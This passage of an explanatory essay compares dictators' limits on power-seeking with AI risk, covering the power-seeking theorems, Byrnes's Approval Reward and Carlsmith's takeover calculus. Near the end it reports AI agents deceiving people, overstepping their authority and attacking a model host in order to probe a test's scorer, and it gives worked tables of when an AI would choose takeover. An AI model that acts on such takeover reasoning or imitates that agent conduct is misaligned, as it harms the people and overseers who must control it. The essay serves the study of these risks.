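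The list also includes only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines. Althaus and his co-authors focus on intentional deaths because these reveal more about what people ultimately want, and they are interested in a distant future when technology may let powerful people get whatever they want. The list is therefore not a full account of the harm that ideologies cause. During the Great Leap, a believer in Beijing could set the targets, and a careerist in the provinces could enforce them without believing in the ideology. Althaus and his co-authors accept that many people in fanatical movements are opportunists or conformists. They also describe members outbidding each other with ever more extreme views to prove their loyalty, much as the county leaders did with their harvest claims.

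A fanatic resembles an unbounded maximizer in one important way, which is that he puts one cause above everything else. A rival who wants power may accept half the country and a seat in the cabinet, but a fanatic may see any compromise as a betrayal. His certainty makes him less like a maximizer in searching for better plans, however. He has no reason to look for them if he thinks he already knows the answer, and his subordinates have good reason not to suggest any. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists this kind of poor judgement among fanaticism's disadvantages.

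A fanatic's goal can also be completed, like the dictator's wish for one portrait in every school. A man who wants everyone on Earth to share his religion may have to conquer his neighbours, but he could stop once everyone had converted.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" differently, to mean a willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Althaus and his co-authors warn against confusing the two senses. The philosophers' fanatic is closer to the ruler with linear utility, who would accept ten double-or-nothing wars in a row. A political fanatic need not calculate any odds, particularly if he is certain he will win.

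### Conquerors without a cause

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that the Mongols killed enormous numbers of people simply because they wanted an empire. He wrote that magically removing all fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. A co-author replied that Genghis may have had religious motives too. Some historians think he came to believe that the supreme god, Tengri, had given him a great destiny. At first this destiny covered only Mongolia, but it grew with his victories until he regarded anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy.

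The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. He compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without a rider. He thought the real cause was that the Mongols were much stronger than their neighbours. The essay's author replied that a large imbalance of power can also prevent wars, as it arguably did between 1990 and 2015, so the values of the stronger side matter most. He also worried less about pure conquerors over the long run, because they would be more willing to bargain and would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

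If the account of Genghis's growing ambition is right, success increased his appetite instead of satisfying it. He also planned beyond his own death more successfully than the three dictators. He chose his son Ögedei as heir, and his descendants continued to expand the empire for decades. A conqueror like this may fit the description of an unbounded maximizer better than a fanatic does, since he can use any tactic or ally that works and there is always another country to take. Alexander the Great also seems to have had a huge appetite for conquest. He turned back in India in 326 BC because his exhausted army refused to march further.

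But history books may give a misleading picture of conquerors, because someone who takes one province and then stops rarely becomes famous for it. Otto von Bismarck is an exception. He led Prussia through three wars between 1864 and 1871 that united Germany under the Prussian king. He then called the new country "saturated" and spent most of the next two decades trying to prevent another major war. He also feared an alliance against Germany, so we can't be sure he stopped because he was satisfied. But he shows that a leader can use war ruthlessly to reach a goal and then not want more territory.

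How much harm a ruler does depends heavily on how many people he controls and how little he cares what happens to them, and much less on whether his wants have a limit. In the example of the two villages, the richer one was only 8 tonnes short of the grain it needed, about 4% of its harvest. An error of that size, repeated across a country of more than 600 million people, could kill millions by starvation, even if the ruler wanted only a fixed amount of grain.

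## Can a leader with limited wants still seek power without limit?

Leaders with limited wants might still seek power without limit. A ruler who wants only a fixed amount of grain, for example, still has to stop other people from taking it. If that requires more soldiers every year, he may end up conquering his neighbours to protect the same amount of grain.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with limited wants can still seek power without limit. In the chapter "Of the Difference of Manners", he wrote that all people have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", but that greed is not always the reason. Some people would be content with moderate power but can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more. A farmer content with one field, for example, might buy the hill above it so that nobody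 can divert his stream, and then have to protect the hill as well.

In a later chapter, Hobbes explains that nobody is completely safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining others in the same danger. A king who doubles his guard is still at risk, since one of the new guards may kill him.

Hobbes wrote, however, that once kings have secured their position through laws at home or wars abroad, they want something new. Some want fame from further conquests, but others want ease and pleasure, or flattery for their skill in some art, as Nero did for his lyre playing. Hobbes thought desire never ends because satisfying one desire leads to the next. An unbounded maximizer wants ever more of the same thing, whereas a king who moves on from border forts to banquets and then to poetry has stopped wanting more forts, even if he is never satisfied.

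### How much safety a ruler will buy

Suppose a ruler wants only to stay in office and has a 10% risk of losing it this year. He can take over institutions such as the courts, newspapers and banks, and each takeover halves his remaining risk.

| Unit of control | Risk before | Risk after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Second | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Third | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25 |

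Suppose each unit of control also costs him the equivalent of 2 points of risk, perhaps because he pays for it out of his soldiers' wages. He buys two units and stops, since the third would lower his risk by only 1.25 points. If the price falls to 0.1 points, he buys six. If control costs nothing, he never stops, because every unit makes him a little safer. He wants the same thing in all three cases, and only the cost limits how much power he takes.

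This ruler would always accept more power if he had to give up nothing for it, although he has no interest in power for its own sake. Such an offer is usually a good test of whether someone has had enough, but it would give the wrong answer here. How much he would give up for more power is more informative. He would give up to 5 points for the first unit but less than 0.01 for the tenth, while a ruler who simply loves control might give up as much for the tenth as for the first.

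The gains shrink this quickly only because he looks one year ahead. Suppose he hopes to rule for another 20 years and faces the same risk every year. His chance of lasting that long is 12% with no extra control, 36% with one unit, 60% with two and 78% with three. The second unit now helps him slightly more than the first, and the third still adds about 17 points. A ruler with modest wants may therefore take much more power if he plans far ahead.

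Rulers who seek safety can also make each other less safe. Suppose two neighbouring kings each have a 10% risk of losing their thrones. Either can raise an army that halves his own risk and doubles his neighbour's, but paying for it is as bad for him as 2 percentage points of added risk. The table adds one king's risk to the cost of his army, if he raises one, so lower numbers are better for him.

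| | His neighbour raises no army | His neighbour raises an army |
|---|---|---|
| He raises no army | 10 | 20 |
| He raises an army | 7 | 12 |

Neither king wants anything that belongs to the other, but each is better off with an army whatever the other does. Both therefore raise one and end up at 12, which is worse than where they started. If the same is true of bigger armies, both will expand theirs next year and be worse off again. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

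### Why modest goals can still favour power

Some AI researchers extend the argument to goals other than safety. Power keeps options open, and most goals are easier to achieve with more options. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a satisficer, who settles for any outcome that is good enough, has no less reason to seek power than a maximizer.

Suppose a general has won a civil war. If he gives up power, he can only go home to his farm. If he keeps it, he can later rebuild the capital or reform the church. He will choose at random among the outcomes that meet his standard. We know nothing about his tastes, so each of the three outcomes is equally likely to meet it.

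If only one of the three is good enough, he has a two in three chance of needing power to get it. If two are good enough, there are three equally likely pairs. He keeps power for certain if the pair is the capital and the church, and half the time if the pair includes the farm, so the average is again two in three. If all three are good enough, the chance is still two in three. Lowering his standard therefore doesn't change how often he keeps power, and a maximizer with unknown tastes would keep it just as often.

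On Turner's account, the tendency to seek power comes from an agent's goal determining its choice, so that a different goal would have led to a different choice, rather than from wanting a lot. Imitation is an exception because the choice doesn't depend on the agent's goal. For example, a president who leaves after two terms because all her predecessors did will leave whatever her policy goals are.

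The two-in-three figure applies only when we don't know what the general wants. If we learn that he misses his farm and has never thought about the church, we should expect him to go home. We know a lot about what people want, so a result about agents with unknown goals is only a starting point for predicting what a particular ruler will do.

### What the theorems leave out

Turner and others have published power-seeking theorems, mathematical results meant to show that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that they support much less than people think. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to take control from humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad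 finds that several of the theorems show only that agents have some reason to keep their options open or to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He objects that the theorems often describe agents with little or no moral motivation, so we can't use them to predict what agents with scruples would do.

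This example is less reassuring about dictators, who may have fewer scruples than a philosophy professor. But Thorstad's point about degree applies to them too. Almost any dictator could find a use for more power, but we can't infer from that alone what he would sacrifice to get it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of that idea is true. In his framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent that maximizes expected utility never has a reason to prefer the position with fewer options, and may give something up to get the other. But real choices rarely work like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that unless we know something about an agent's goals, we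 can't rank some positions by power in a way that predicts what it will choose.

His proof can be told as a story about a royal court. Four princes might inherit the throne, and a minister can take one of two jobs. As keeper of the list, he can remove one prince, and the court will draw lots among the other three. As master of ceremonies, he can promote one prince, which gives that prince a one in two chance and each of the others one in six.

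| What the minister wants | Chance of success as keeper of the list | Chance of success as master of ceremonies |
|---|---|---|
| To keep out a prince who would have him killed | 100% | 83% |
| To put his favourite prince on the throne | 33% | 50% |

Neither job is simply more powerful than the other, and the frightened minister should choose the list while the ambitious one should choose the ceremonies. Tarsney notes that an agent who is easy to please will particularly want the power to prevent a few terrible outcomes. A leader with limited wants may therefore seek power mainly to block threats. This can still lead to violence, because the surest way to block a dangerous prince may be to murder him.

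This problem disappears if someone can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes everything that both jobs offer, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents who have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Even these agents may not try if they would have to give up a lot or if they expect to do very well without it.

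Tarsney thinks the theory may be relatively uninformative in a world like today's. Nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and usually rules out a quiet private life. Nearly all human rulers have lived in such a world, so their moderation may partly reflect the options available to them. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so the results don't cover Turner's satisficers.

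### What happens to former rulers

Rulers may cling to power because losing it is dangerous. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) reports how leaders lost office and what happened to them afterwards. About 8% of those who left in a regular way, such as after an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular way, such as through a coup.

Judging by these figures, staying in office can be more dangerous than leaving. If a ruler has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year, and an 80% chance of exile, jail or death if overthrown, his risk of such a fate is 8% in the first year and about 33% over five years. If the averages apply to him, a ruler who cared only about his own safety should retire while he can do so by the rules.

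But they may not. Many of the leaders who left peacefully were presumably elected politicians with no crimes to answer for, and a dictator who has jailed thousands of people would have more to fear. The 80% also includes exiles, some of whom do well. The Argentine army overthrew Juan Perón in 1955, and he returned from exile to become president again in 1973.

Goemans also used the data to study diversionary war, in which a leader starts a conflict abroad to save himself at home. Earlier studies had reached mixed results. He found that international conflict barely affects a leader's risk of losing office through regular means, such as an election. For example, voters removed Winston Churchill just after victory in Europe and George H. W. Bush after he won the Gulf War. But conflict significantly affects the risk of irregular removal. Goemans concludes that the logic of diversionary war holds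 only for leaders who fear a coup or something similar.

Idi Amin of Uganda is one of his examples. In 1978 Amin's vice-president had a highly suspicious car accident, and soldiers loyal to the vice-president revolted. When some fled to Tanzania, Amin sent his army after them and started a war. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanians had fought. Their commanders concluded these were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left there to look like battle deaths. The war didn't save Amin, because the Tanzanians drove him out of the country the following year.

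Fear of punishment may also prolong a war. In earlier work, Goemans argued that this fear explains why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realized they were losing. If even a modest defeat would mean exile or death, a leader has little more to lose from a crushing one, so he may as well gamble on a small chance of victory, even though his soldiers have more to lose. A leader who only wants to survive can therefore cause as much destruction as one who wants an empire.

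There is less evidence on whether this fear makes rulers cling to office. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009), which describes a dataset of political leaders, reports that transitions to democracy since the 1970s were more likely to fail where autocrats were punished after leaving office. Fear could explain this, since a president whose predecessor died in prison has a reason to stay. But countries that punish their former rulers may also have more violent politics, which could ruin a transition even if the president were willing to go.

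### Would a secure dictator want the same things?

If dictators do terrible things mainly to protect themselves, they might stop once they were safe. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 online forum post, started a long argument about this. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, here means roughly what a person would want if he had everything he needed, knew far more and had plenty of time to reflect.

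The post's author thinks that Putin has done terrible things, but that much of what looks like cruelty in dictators comes from the demands of the job. A ruler who depends on a few supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. Without that pressure, he would probably still enjoy being admired, but his admirers wouldn't have to suffer for it. The author also believes that the competition to rule a country selects mostly for competence and much less for evil.

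Several readers disagreed. One replied that many people enjoy having power over others and get a different kind of pleasure from terrorizing them. Another knew people who had won scholarships for their "leadership potential" and loved to crush other people's wills. A third suspected that people who act ruthlessly for long enough come to value ruthlessness itself. If so, a dictator may no longer want to change by the time he is safe.

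Commenters on a reply post, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, argued about whether politics favours people who enjoy cruelty. One said that baseball players have to run, but people who love running don't have an advantage in baseball. Another answered that people who love running do more of it and so get better at it.

One commenter looked for evidence among hereditary rulers who had been under little pressure. He judged that roughly half were fairly good, while the rest let the nobles around them neglect the common people. This was an informal impression, and another reader noted that people have always had reasons to blame a bad king's advisers instead of the king. Most hereditary rulers also didn't have to compete for the throne, so they may be quite unlike leaders who fought for power.

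The economic experiments provide better evidence that some people value power for its own sake, since many participants paid, though only small sums, to make decisions about strangers who couldn't threaten them. Stalin's conduct also counts against the view that dictators are cruel only when they have to be, because his largest purge came in 1937 and 1938, after he had defeated all his rivals for the leadership. But rulers act on how safe they think they are, and Stalin may still have felt unsafe. Some historians think he expected a war and feared traitors at home, and after twenty years of looking for plots, he may have kept finding them.

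One reader imagined a selfish ruler with very advanced technology who wants only a long and comfortable life. The ruler allows activity only in a small area around him and hoards every resource within reach, because he can never be sure how much he will need.

### Cheaper ways to be safe

A leader whose ultimate wants are limited may still seek power without limit. But if he seeks power only as a means to safety, he should seek less of it when he can get safety more easily in some other way.

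Suppose a foreign ally promises to defend the ruler in the first example, which cuts his risk of removal from 10% to 1%. The first unit of control would now gain him only half a point, less than the 2 points he must give up for it, so he seeks none. A ruler who enjoys control for its own sake would seek as much as before. Hobbes thought ordinary people solve this problem by obeying a common power that protects them from each other. A farmer who can take his neighbour to court has less need to buy the hill. A ruler has more difficulty finding this kind of protection because there is usually nobody above him.

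Ghana's 1992 constitution gave Jerry Rawlings and other members of his military government immunity for what they had done in power. He left the presidency on time in 2001 and lived in Ghana until he died in 2020. Immunity gave him less to fear from leaving, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the same constitution limited him to two terms.

Other promises have been less reliable. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for war crimes. Many people thought this was just, but it gave other rulers a reason to distrust offers of asylum.

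Suppose a ruler faces a 10% annual risk of overthrow and thinks there is a 50% chance that his hosts would eventually hand him over. By Goemans's 80% figure, he could stay in office for about nine years before his total risk of exile, jail or death reached 50%. If he is eighty, he may decide to stay until he dies, even if he has for years had as much power as he wanted.

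## What can the human case tell us about AI?

The old ruler who won't trust an offer of asylum may only want to die in his own bed. Skeptics of the argument for AI catastrophe can cite him, along with more vigorous leaders who also stopped short of taking everything, and reason as follows.

1. Ambitious leaders are highly capable.
2. They do not pursue any one thing without limit.
3. So an agent can be highly capable without being an unbounded maximizer.
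4. So capable AI systems need not be unbounded maximizers either.

The third statement follows from the first two, because one exception is enough to refute a rule. The fourth is harder to interpret. If it means only that someone could build a capable AI system that doesn't maximize, few people would object. But we couldn't infer from that how the AI systems that companies actually build will behave, just as a buyer can't infer from one honest used-car dealer that the next one is honest. To be reassured, we would need a reason to think that whatever holds leaders back will also hold back those systems.

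Jenner and Treutlein in effect question whether leaders are capable enough to be a useful comparison, since they worry about systems that can do what all of humanity together cannot. One reader of Byrnes's work rejects the second step. He thinks people are ruthless power-seekers, and seem otherwise only to observers with a naive idea of how to gain power. That may explain why politicians are polite, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive plays golf when he or she could be closing a deal.

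Byrnes accepts that capable humans often don't behave like ruthless planners, but rejects the fourth step for the kind of AI he expects. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein largely accept that step for language models. Carlsmith thinks the danger depends less on whether an AI maximizes anything than on what it would gain by seizing power and how easily it could do so.

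### Approval Reward

In December 2025 Byrnes proposed an explanation of what restrains people. He thinks the brain has a reward function, a built-in rule that makes some things feel good, such as eating when hungry, and others bad, such as pain. He calls one part of it Approval Reward. When a baker watches a customer bite into a bun, she feels good if the customer enjoys it and bad if the customer grimaces. The same reward works when she only imagines the customer, so she can feel proud of throwing out a stale batch when nobody else is in the shop. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward probably operates thousands of times a day in most people. He hypothesizes that it comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

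On Byrnes's account, approval motivates much of the behavior that we usually credit to foresight. He thinks that someone who puts up with three months of saving to buy a car also gets an immediate reward, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. A plan that nobody would admire offers no immediate reward for starting, so most people never start it, however well it would work. If he is right, approval limits how widely people search for extreme options as well as how they treat each other.

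Approval also makes people's goals less fixed. They are usually happy for their goals to change over the years if their friends and heroes would approve of the new ones. A pure planner would resist such a change. If its goal is a cure for cancer, it would try to keep that goal until somebody finds one, because otherwise it might stop working too early.

Byrnes thinks sociopaths have only a very weak form of this reward and of a related one for sympathy. When a reader asked why sociopaths often want to dominate people anyway, he replied that the wish for dominance comes mainly from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths and weak in others. He estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce social norms for their own sake, and thinks this lets societies keep the rest under control.

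Many AI researchers expect future systems to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Byrnes thinks such systems will have no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, and that an ordinary reward can't replace it. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when she isn't looking. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the question of what code would produce good social motives unsolved.

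His February 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, adds an argument about where an AI's ability comes from. An AI that runs a company successfully for years can't be acting at random, and Byrnes sees only two ways it could find actions that work. It may search for actions that bring about the future it wants, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do, and he thinks this makes it ruthless by default. Or it may copy what skilled people do, including their restraint. He puts today's language models in this second group and thinks such systems will never get far beyond what people already know.

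Byrnes illustrates the limit by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They have to develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did. He argues that which new ideas they keep must depend on which ones achieve results, and that over the centuries this selection will gradually outweigh what the models first learned from people.

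One reader objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, so a model could become a strong planner while keeping the human-like goals it started with. He added that people invented writing, so a really good imitation of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that would carry over to a new subject. The reader thought developers could probably build inventive systems from language models, but would likely make them ruthless by accident.

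Another reader doubted that Approval Reward is precise enough to test, since Byrnes can use it to explain even saving for a car. This is a serious weakness, because it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against the idea. Even if a woman saves for the car in secret, Byrnes can say that she imagined her friends' admiration.

### Leaders without the restraint

If a lack of Approval Reward were enough to turn a capable person into an unbounded maximizer, leaders high in psychopathy should come closest. Narcissists are a poor test because their need for admiration may make them unusually sensitive to approval. Byrnes lists status-seeking among the effects of Approval Reward, and a president who prolongs a war to protect his image may be an example of Approval Reward at its worst.

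There is little direct evidence about psychopathic leaders, but people high in psychopathy tend to be impatient. Stalin, one of Althaus and Baumann's examples of a ruler with strong dark traits, ignored warnings of the German invasion. If such people lack the main restraint and still fail to maximize, other factors must limit them.

A reader of Byrnes's work pointed to the laziness and impulsivity of sociopaths and wondered whether minds with rewards such as approval are generally more effective than minds without them. If so, a ruthless AI might also be lazy and disorganized. Byrnes thinks these weaknesses come from the way sociopathy arises in human brains, through chronically low arousal, which makes people bored and eager for thrills. An AI could lack Approval Reward without having that problem.

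Another reader imagined an intelligent sociopath who just wants to have a good time. He charms people when that is easier than fighting them, and enjoys what others have already built. He has no scruples about taking over the world, but no particular reason to go to the trouble. A person without restraints can pursue a goal to its extreme, but only if he has such a goal and the persistence to pursue it.

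Byrnes also suggests why evolution favoured a desire for approval. An ideal planner could win allies whenever they were useful and drop them when they weren't. Real people are poor planners, so they do better if they enjoy being liked for its own sake. He compares this to pain, because people who can't feel it are often careless about injuries even when they know the damage will cause them problems later. A psychopathic leader may similarly lack both the enjoyment of being liked and the foresight to make up for its absence.

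If psychopathic leaders fall short of unbounded maximization because humans plan badly, the evidence on leaders is compatible with Byrnes's theory but gives it little support. We can't infer from that evidence that an AI that plans well would also fall short, or that it would be ruthless. The case for ruthlessness depends on Byrnes's claims about how training shapes an AI's goals, which studies of dictators can't test.

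### Machines that imitate people

The human case applies most directly to AI systems that learn from human examples. Older arguments for catastrophe relied on the premise that we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. Salib and Goldstein think this premise matters less for a machine that becomes intelligent by imitating human writing, since it will probably pick up roughly human goals too. They add that language models became excellent at reasoning without appearing to become maximizers. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them again. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing that.

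Salib and Goldstein, writing in May 2025, warn that a language model's human-like goals may drift during a second phase of training that developers had begun to use. This phase rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien, learned in a similar way. Salib and Goldstein's conclusion about language models is therefore weaker for systems that get more of their ability from this phase.

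Human-like goals are also not very reassuring in themselves. Salib and Goldstein point out that competition for scarce resources leads people into everything from petty crime to war, and that AI systems may compete with humanity in the same way. They propose letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperation. But an AI system could do great harm even if it had nothing to gain from conflict. A system that exaggerated harvests to please its superiors, as county leaders did in the Great Leap Forward, could help cause a famine without maximizing anything.

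### When seizing power would pay

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. It would have to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It would have to think of taking over in the first place, and to care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Even then, its choice would depend on five things:

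- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it would be to succeed
- how bad it would be to try and fail

Suppose a failed takeover attempt is worth 0 to an AI, and a successful one is worth 1 minus a penalty for the wrongs the AI has to commit. The expected value of trying is then the chance of success multiplied by the value of success after the penalty.

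| Value of best peaceful option | Dislike of the wrongs involved | Chance of success | Value of trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.57 | Peace |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.94 | Takeover |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.79 | Peace |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.57 | Takeover |

An AI that is fairly happy with peace leaves humanity alone at a 60% chance of success but tries to take over at 99%, even though its wants are the same. No human ruler has had close to a 99% chance of taking over the world, so we don't know how many would have tried. Stronger scruples can still keep the AI peaceful when it is almost sure to win. The last row shows the worry of one critic of Carlsmith, who expects an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that it would get almost nothing out of peace. Even a moderate chance of success would then be enough for it to attempt a takeover.

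Carlsmith thinks the usual argument for catastrophe relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily, by many different routes. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that wants at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Similarly, the ruler who wanted only to stay in office kept taking more control when he gave up nothing by doing so. Carlsmith contrasts the AI with a man who wants a paperclip but also wants to spend the week with his family. This man would hardly leave them for a month-long campaign of conquest just to be slightly surer of the paperclip.

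In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that an AI with many complicated wants will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that such a want gives the AI some reason to take over, but its other motives may outweigh that reason.

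Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that optimized the distant future extremely hard, but he doesn't think developers should build that kind of AI. He would rather they build systems that follow instructions safely, with motives that concern actions more than outcomes. Such a system would refuse to tell a lie today even if refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Its motives wouldn't have to be good enough to guide the whole future. Similarly, a soldier can have foolish ideas about how to run the country and still refuse to fire on a crowd.

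This kind of restraint may conflict with the work people want done. If a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible without breaking the law, the AI has a reason to look for legal but harmful actions. Safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem, because closing off one bad option leads the system to the next. Carlsmith takes the problem seriously, and it is worse for a system with many options. He was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

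### Giving an AI what it wants

One way to make peace more attractive to an AI is to satisfy its wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give AI systems nearly everything they want that costs little, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. The essay compares these wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but someone with regular meals can get hungry every day and still treat others well.

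For example, an AI might want a high score after each task, however well it did the task. Developers could promise it a high score every time, plus a small bonus for good work. It would then have less reason to cheat, and if it also wanted to be helpful, it could concentrate on that. The AI has to believe the promise, just as a ruler offered asylum has to believe the offer. In the essay's example, the AI won't attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above about 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep their word. That threshold is about 94% if the AI is 95% confident, and just under 50% if it is 50% confident.

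The essay doesn't claim that guaranteeing an AI high scores would work for systems vastly more powerful than humanity. It could also backfire if the AI had hidden ambitions. Suppose 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power. Once it has the scores, the desire for power may drive most of what it does, although it could still lose those scores if it were caught seeking power. An AI with guaranteed scores might also put in less effort and give up when its code keeps failing a test.

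It can also be hard to find out what an AI wants. The essay describes a small trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two samples, it reluctantly chose a donation of $50 to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it refused to choose. A model might answer like this because it has no such preferences, or because it has learned that developers would disapprove of them.

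### How current systems behave

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can stop when they have enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran models through long simulations based on simple ideas from biology and economics. In some, the model had to keep a quantity within a healthy range, as the body does with its temperature. In others, it had to use a resource sustainably or balance several goals, each with diminishing returns. At every step, the model received the current figures and a score for its last action.

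In tests by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, language models often did well at first, then began to push a single measure upward without limit, and they usually didn't recover. The failures began long before the models' context windows were full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models seem to balance several limited goals but may have an underlying bias toward maximizing one.

In the tests with a healthy range, the score rose and then fell, like the true value of moving farm workers into the steel mills. But the minister had only his steel figures to go by, while the models had access to their falling scores, so their failure isn't a case of Goodhart's law. It may not be unbounded maximizing either, because a model that has started repeating its last few moves could produce the same rising numbers. Still, a limit offers little protection if a system stays within it only for the first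 part of a task.

Other evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) covers an attack by AI agents on a company that hosts AI models, and suggests that the agents' main motive was to understand how a test's automated scorer worked.

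Understanding or beating a test is a small goal compared with ruling a country, but these agents still took drastic steps to achieve it, as if Carlsmith's traveller had considered buying the airline. They partly passed the test of search without showing much desire for power.

### Which human limits would carry over?

Whether an AI ever has enough of something depends on how it gets its goals. People lose interest in food after a meal because their bodies regulate hunger, and some experiments suggest that they want less power once they are free of other people's control. An AI has no body to regulate what it wants. It may learn a sense of "enough" from human writing, or designers may give it a goal that it can complete, but neither is certain to work. For example, an AI that has made the million paperclips it was asked for could keep counting them to become a little more certain of the total,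 whereas a person would get tired and stop.

Distraction is less likely to carry over to AI. Hitler spent his evenings watching films, and people who resolve to go to the gym every day often stay at home. Such lapses are one reason human plans fail. Developers want to remove this weakness from AI, because customers will pay for an assistant that can finish a week-long job. Today's models may still lose track of what they are doing, as in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations, but we shouldn't rely on that for safety.

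An AI could permanently have competing interests, which are different from lapses of attention. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with two goals, X and Y, whose utility is log(X) + log(Y). Doubling either one adds the same amount of utility, however much the AI already has. If it has 100 units of X and 10 of Y, ten more units would double Y but raise X by only a tenth. The AI therefore has a reason to keep dividing its time between the two forever. Neither goal outranks the other, so the AI fails the test of priority. But more of either goal always adds utility, and more power would help it with both.

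AI systems could also have short time horizons if developers want them to. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that has to bring someone coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world wouldn't help unless it could do so in that time. He thinks companies will want some systems to plan over months or years, but sees less commercial reason to build ones that care about the whole future of the universe. Human horizons are short partly because people age and die, which an AI system doesn't have to do. One reader of Byrnes's work said he wouldn't trust even himself with a pill that made him superintelligent and immortal.

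The length of a safe horizon also depends on how fast an AI works. A minister can't do much in an afternoon, but a system that could do a year's work in that time might gain a lot of power and use it before its deadline. Like the warlord who took the seed grain, it could also do lasting damage without caring about what happened afterwards.

AI systems already depend on people to build their chips and keep the electricity on, which limits them. A system trying to take over might also need help from other AI systems with different goals, which would put it in roughly the position of a ruler who has to pay his officers. Carlsmith points out that the system would then have to share the gains, and that this has received little attention in the usual arguments.

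An AI may be able to make copies of itself, which no ruler can do. Copies that all want the same future could work together without payment. But if each copy wants a high score only for itself, they are rivals, like brothers who each want the throne.

Every ruler has depended on soldiers and officials, and people can also remove this limit themselves by giving those jobs to AI systems. The Romanian army stopped using force for Ceauşescu although it could have continued. If Byrnes is right, soldiers sometimes refuse such orders partly because they care what other people would think of them. He expects machines based on reinforcement learning to lack that motive unless someone works out how to build it in.
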